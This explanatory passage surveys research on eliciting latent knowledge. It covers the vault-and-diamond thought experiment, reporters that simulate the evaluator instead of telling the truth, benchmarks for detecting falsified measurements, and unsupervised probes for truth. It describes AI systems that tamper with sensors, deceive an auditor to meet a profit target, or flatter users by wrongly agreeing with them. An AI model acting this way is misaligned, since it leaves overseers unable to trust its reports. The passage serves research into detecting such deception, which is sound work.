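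*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of this argument. If a system can learn to predict the mistakes an evaluator makes during training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce either an honest system or one that gives the evaluator's answers.

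The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and real training methods have inductive biases that could favour either reporter. It also covers only methods that evaluate a system by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine how the reporter computes its answers.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

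Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that works however capable the system becomes. Their counterexamples therefore do not show that a remedy would fail in practice.

Penalizing complicated reporters might favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to include a model of how people interpret what they see, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. If the model of a person takes 10 million bits and the dictionary takes 1 million, the penalty selects the translator. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor describes the room atom by atom, a dictionary that specifies which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a vault might take 50 million bits. The penalty would then select the simulator, since the model of a person still takes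 10 million.

Penalizing computing time looks somewhat more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to work out a person's conclusions separately. But if those conclusions are easy to work out, a large enough predictor again makes translation slower than simulation.

People could also compare a reporter's answers across clips. Suppose a thief uses the same trick in two clips, but the screen is crooked in one and its edge is visible. The human simulator will report a theft only in that clip, and a person who compares the two answers may notice that something is wrong. The counterexample is a reporter that also predicts which answers would survive such a comparison. The computation this takes depends mostly on how people check, so with a large predictor it could still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues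 call this argument "very far from watertight", and think some consistency check might give the translator a lasting advantage.

Better sensors would provide better labels. Suppose people label clips from a sharp video, while the predictor and reporter receive only a blurred copy. A glass replica might pass for a diamond in the blurred copy, so a reporter that simulates a person watching that copy would make mistakes in training. The direct translator would do better because it uses everything the predictor has inferred. But a reporter could instead estimate what a person watching the *sharp* video would conclude. This reporter would do as well as the translator when the sharp video shows what really happened, but would fail whenever the sharp video would mislead a person watching it.

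Christiano and colleagues find the same problem when the labels come from a person who planned the tampering, or from people whose AI assistants have taught them more science. In each case, a reporter can simulate the better-informed person.

Still, better labels reduce the number of cases in which the two reporters differ. If people open the vault and test the stone, only a fake that passes the test will mislead them, which is probably good enough for most vaults. Better labels are less reassuring when a system searches for plans that look good. If one plan in a million fools every sensor, a search through ten million plans will find about ten of them, and nothing in the search favors the plans that don't fool the sensors.

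### Experiments with falsified measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the vault built from short Python programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" then make changes. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but an equally hard rock remains, and the protector has altered the vault so that it always reports full shine and prints "Diamond". All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

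The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code. The training set had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. The measurements were all positive in 10,000 of the untrusted programs, but the diamond was gone in 2,000 of those. The task was to tell these 2,000 from the other 8,000 without any true answers for the untrusted programs. A reporter that relied only on the measurements would give all 10,000 the same score, for an AUC of 0.5.

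One of their methods uses failed attempts at tampering. In another 3,000 untrusted programs, the measurements disagreed, usually because someone had taken the diamond and fooled only some of the sensors. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these programs from trusted ones, then applied it to programs whose measurements were all positive. Because the disagreement serves as a label for tampering, the method does not require anyone to know where the diamond is.

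This method and three others beat simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. Results on the other three datasets were mixed. One consisted of stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and sometimes deceives the auditor instead. The probe for failed tampering did best on these stories but was far from perfect. Probes trained only on trusted stories had AUCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rate faked profits above real ones. On a dataset of functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong, no method clearly beat the baselines, but this is hard to interpret because the model could barely recognise correct functions even after training on the true answers.

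Roger and colleagues wrote the vault's tampering by hand and did not design any of it to evade detection. If a system learned to tamper without ever failing, it would leave no disagreements to learn from.

Another possible clue is the mechanism behind a prediction. When the camera is accurate, the predictor predicts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond, but when a thief has tampered with the camera, it predicts the same picture because of a screen. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses whether a program could detect such differences. In a related experiment, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. The detectors flag cases in which a model's internal features differ substantially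 from those seen in training. They worked well on some tasks, but none worked for all models and tasks.

### Finding the truth without labels

Other methods search a language model's activations for the truth without using labels. Contrast-consistent search, for instance, pairs a question answered "yes" with the same question answered "no", and trains a probe to give the two versions confident and opposite scores, as a truth detector should. But a probe for what most people believe would also give them opposite scores, so this requirement cannot separate the two reporters either.

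*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on data with a distracting feature. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt included a statement that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were true. There, most methods found the speaker's political leaning instead of the truth, even when the prompt was about truth. This may be partly because a model with eight billion weights lacks the knowledge to judge many of the statements.

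The researchers also trained probes on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and then applied the probes to the harder tasks. This is close to the original plan for training the reporter. No method was reliable when the distracting features were present, and combining methods only partly helped.

A different approach is to tell the system how reliable its evaluator is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model that had to judge whether a user's answers to simple sums were right. During training, the reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied, and a label in the prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the model was given a label it had never received, for a perfectly strict evaluator. With that label, the model wrongly agreed with the user in 21.6% of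 tests, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

The average combines two very different outcomes. Six of the nine training runs learned to respond strongly to the label, and three did not. If those three stayed at about 48%, the other six averaged around 8%.

The experiment is also easier than the vault because training sometimes rewarded honesty more than wrongly agreeing. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1, while wrongly agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5. When the evaluator was fairly strict, honesty earned more, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had already seen. In the vault, no label rewards the right answer when the camera footage is misleading.

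### Whether there is an inner fact to report

These remedies assume that the predictor contains a fact about the diamond that a reporter could translate. Christiano and colleagues mostly imagine a predictor that reasons with a tidy network of variables, though they expect real ones to be much messier. A predictor might also use concepts that poorly match human ones such as "diamond". Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that people and the system share the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would mean if a question concerned something with no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

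A predictor may also be able to predict the video without working out whether the diamond is still there. Once a screen covers the lens, the video looks the same whether the thief takes the diamond or leaves it. Training on that video rewards the predictor for representing the screen, but not for keeping track of the diamond. In that case, even the best possible reporter could reveal only that the camera was unreliable, though Christiano and colleagues would consider this enough to reject the plan.

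Roger and colleagues tried to design tasks in which a model must work out the truth before it can predict the measurements, but they acknowledge that no simple test can confirm this. A probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect on their stories, so at least for the stories, the model's activations contained enough information to recover those answers.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes trained to detect a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that tend to accompany it. In truthful clips, the video shows a diamond whenever one is present, so a probe trained on those clips to detect the diamond could be detecting only its picture.

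Longer clips would reward the predictor for keeping track of the diamond. If some of them continued until a guard removed the screen, predicting the last frames would require information about what had happened behind it. Those frames would also provide correct labels for the earlier ones, but only for thefts that were eventually discovered.
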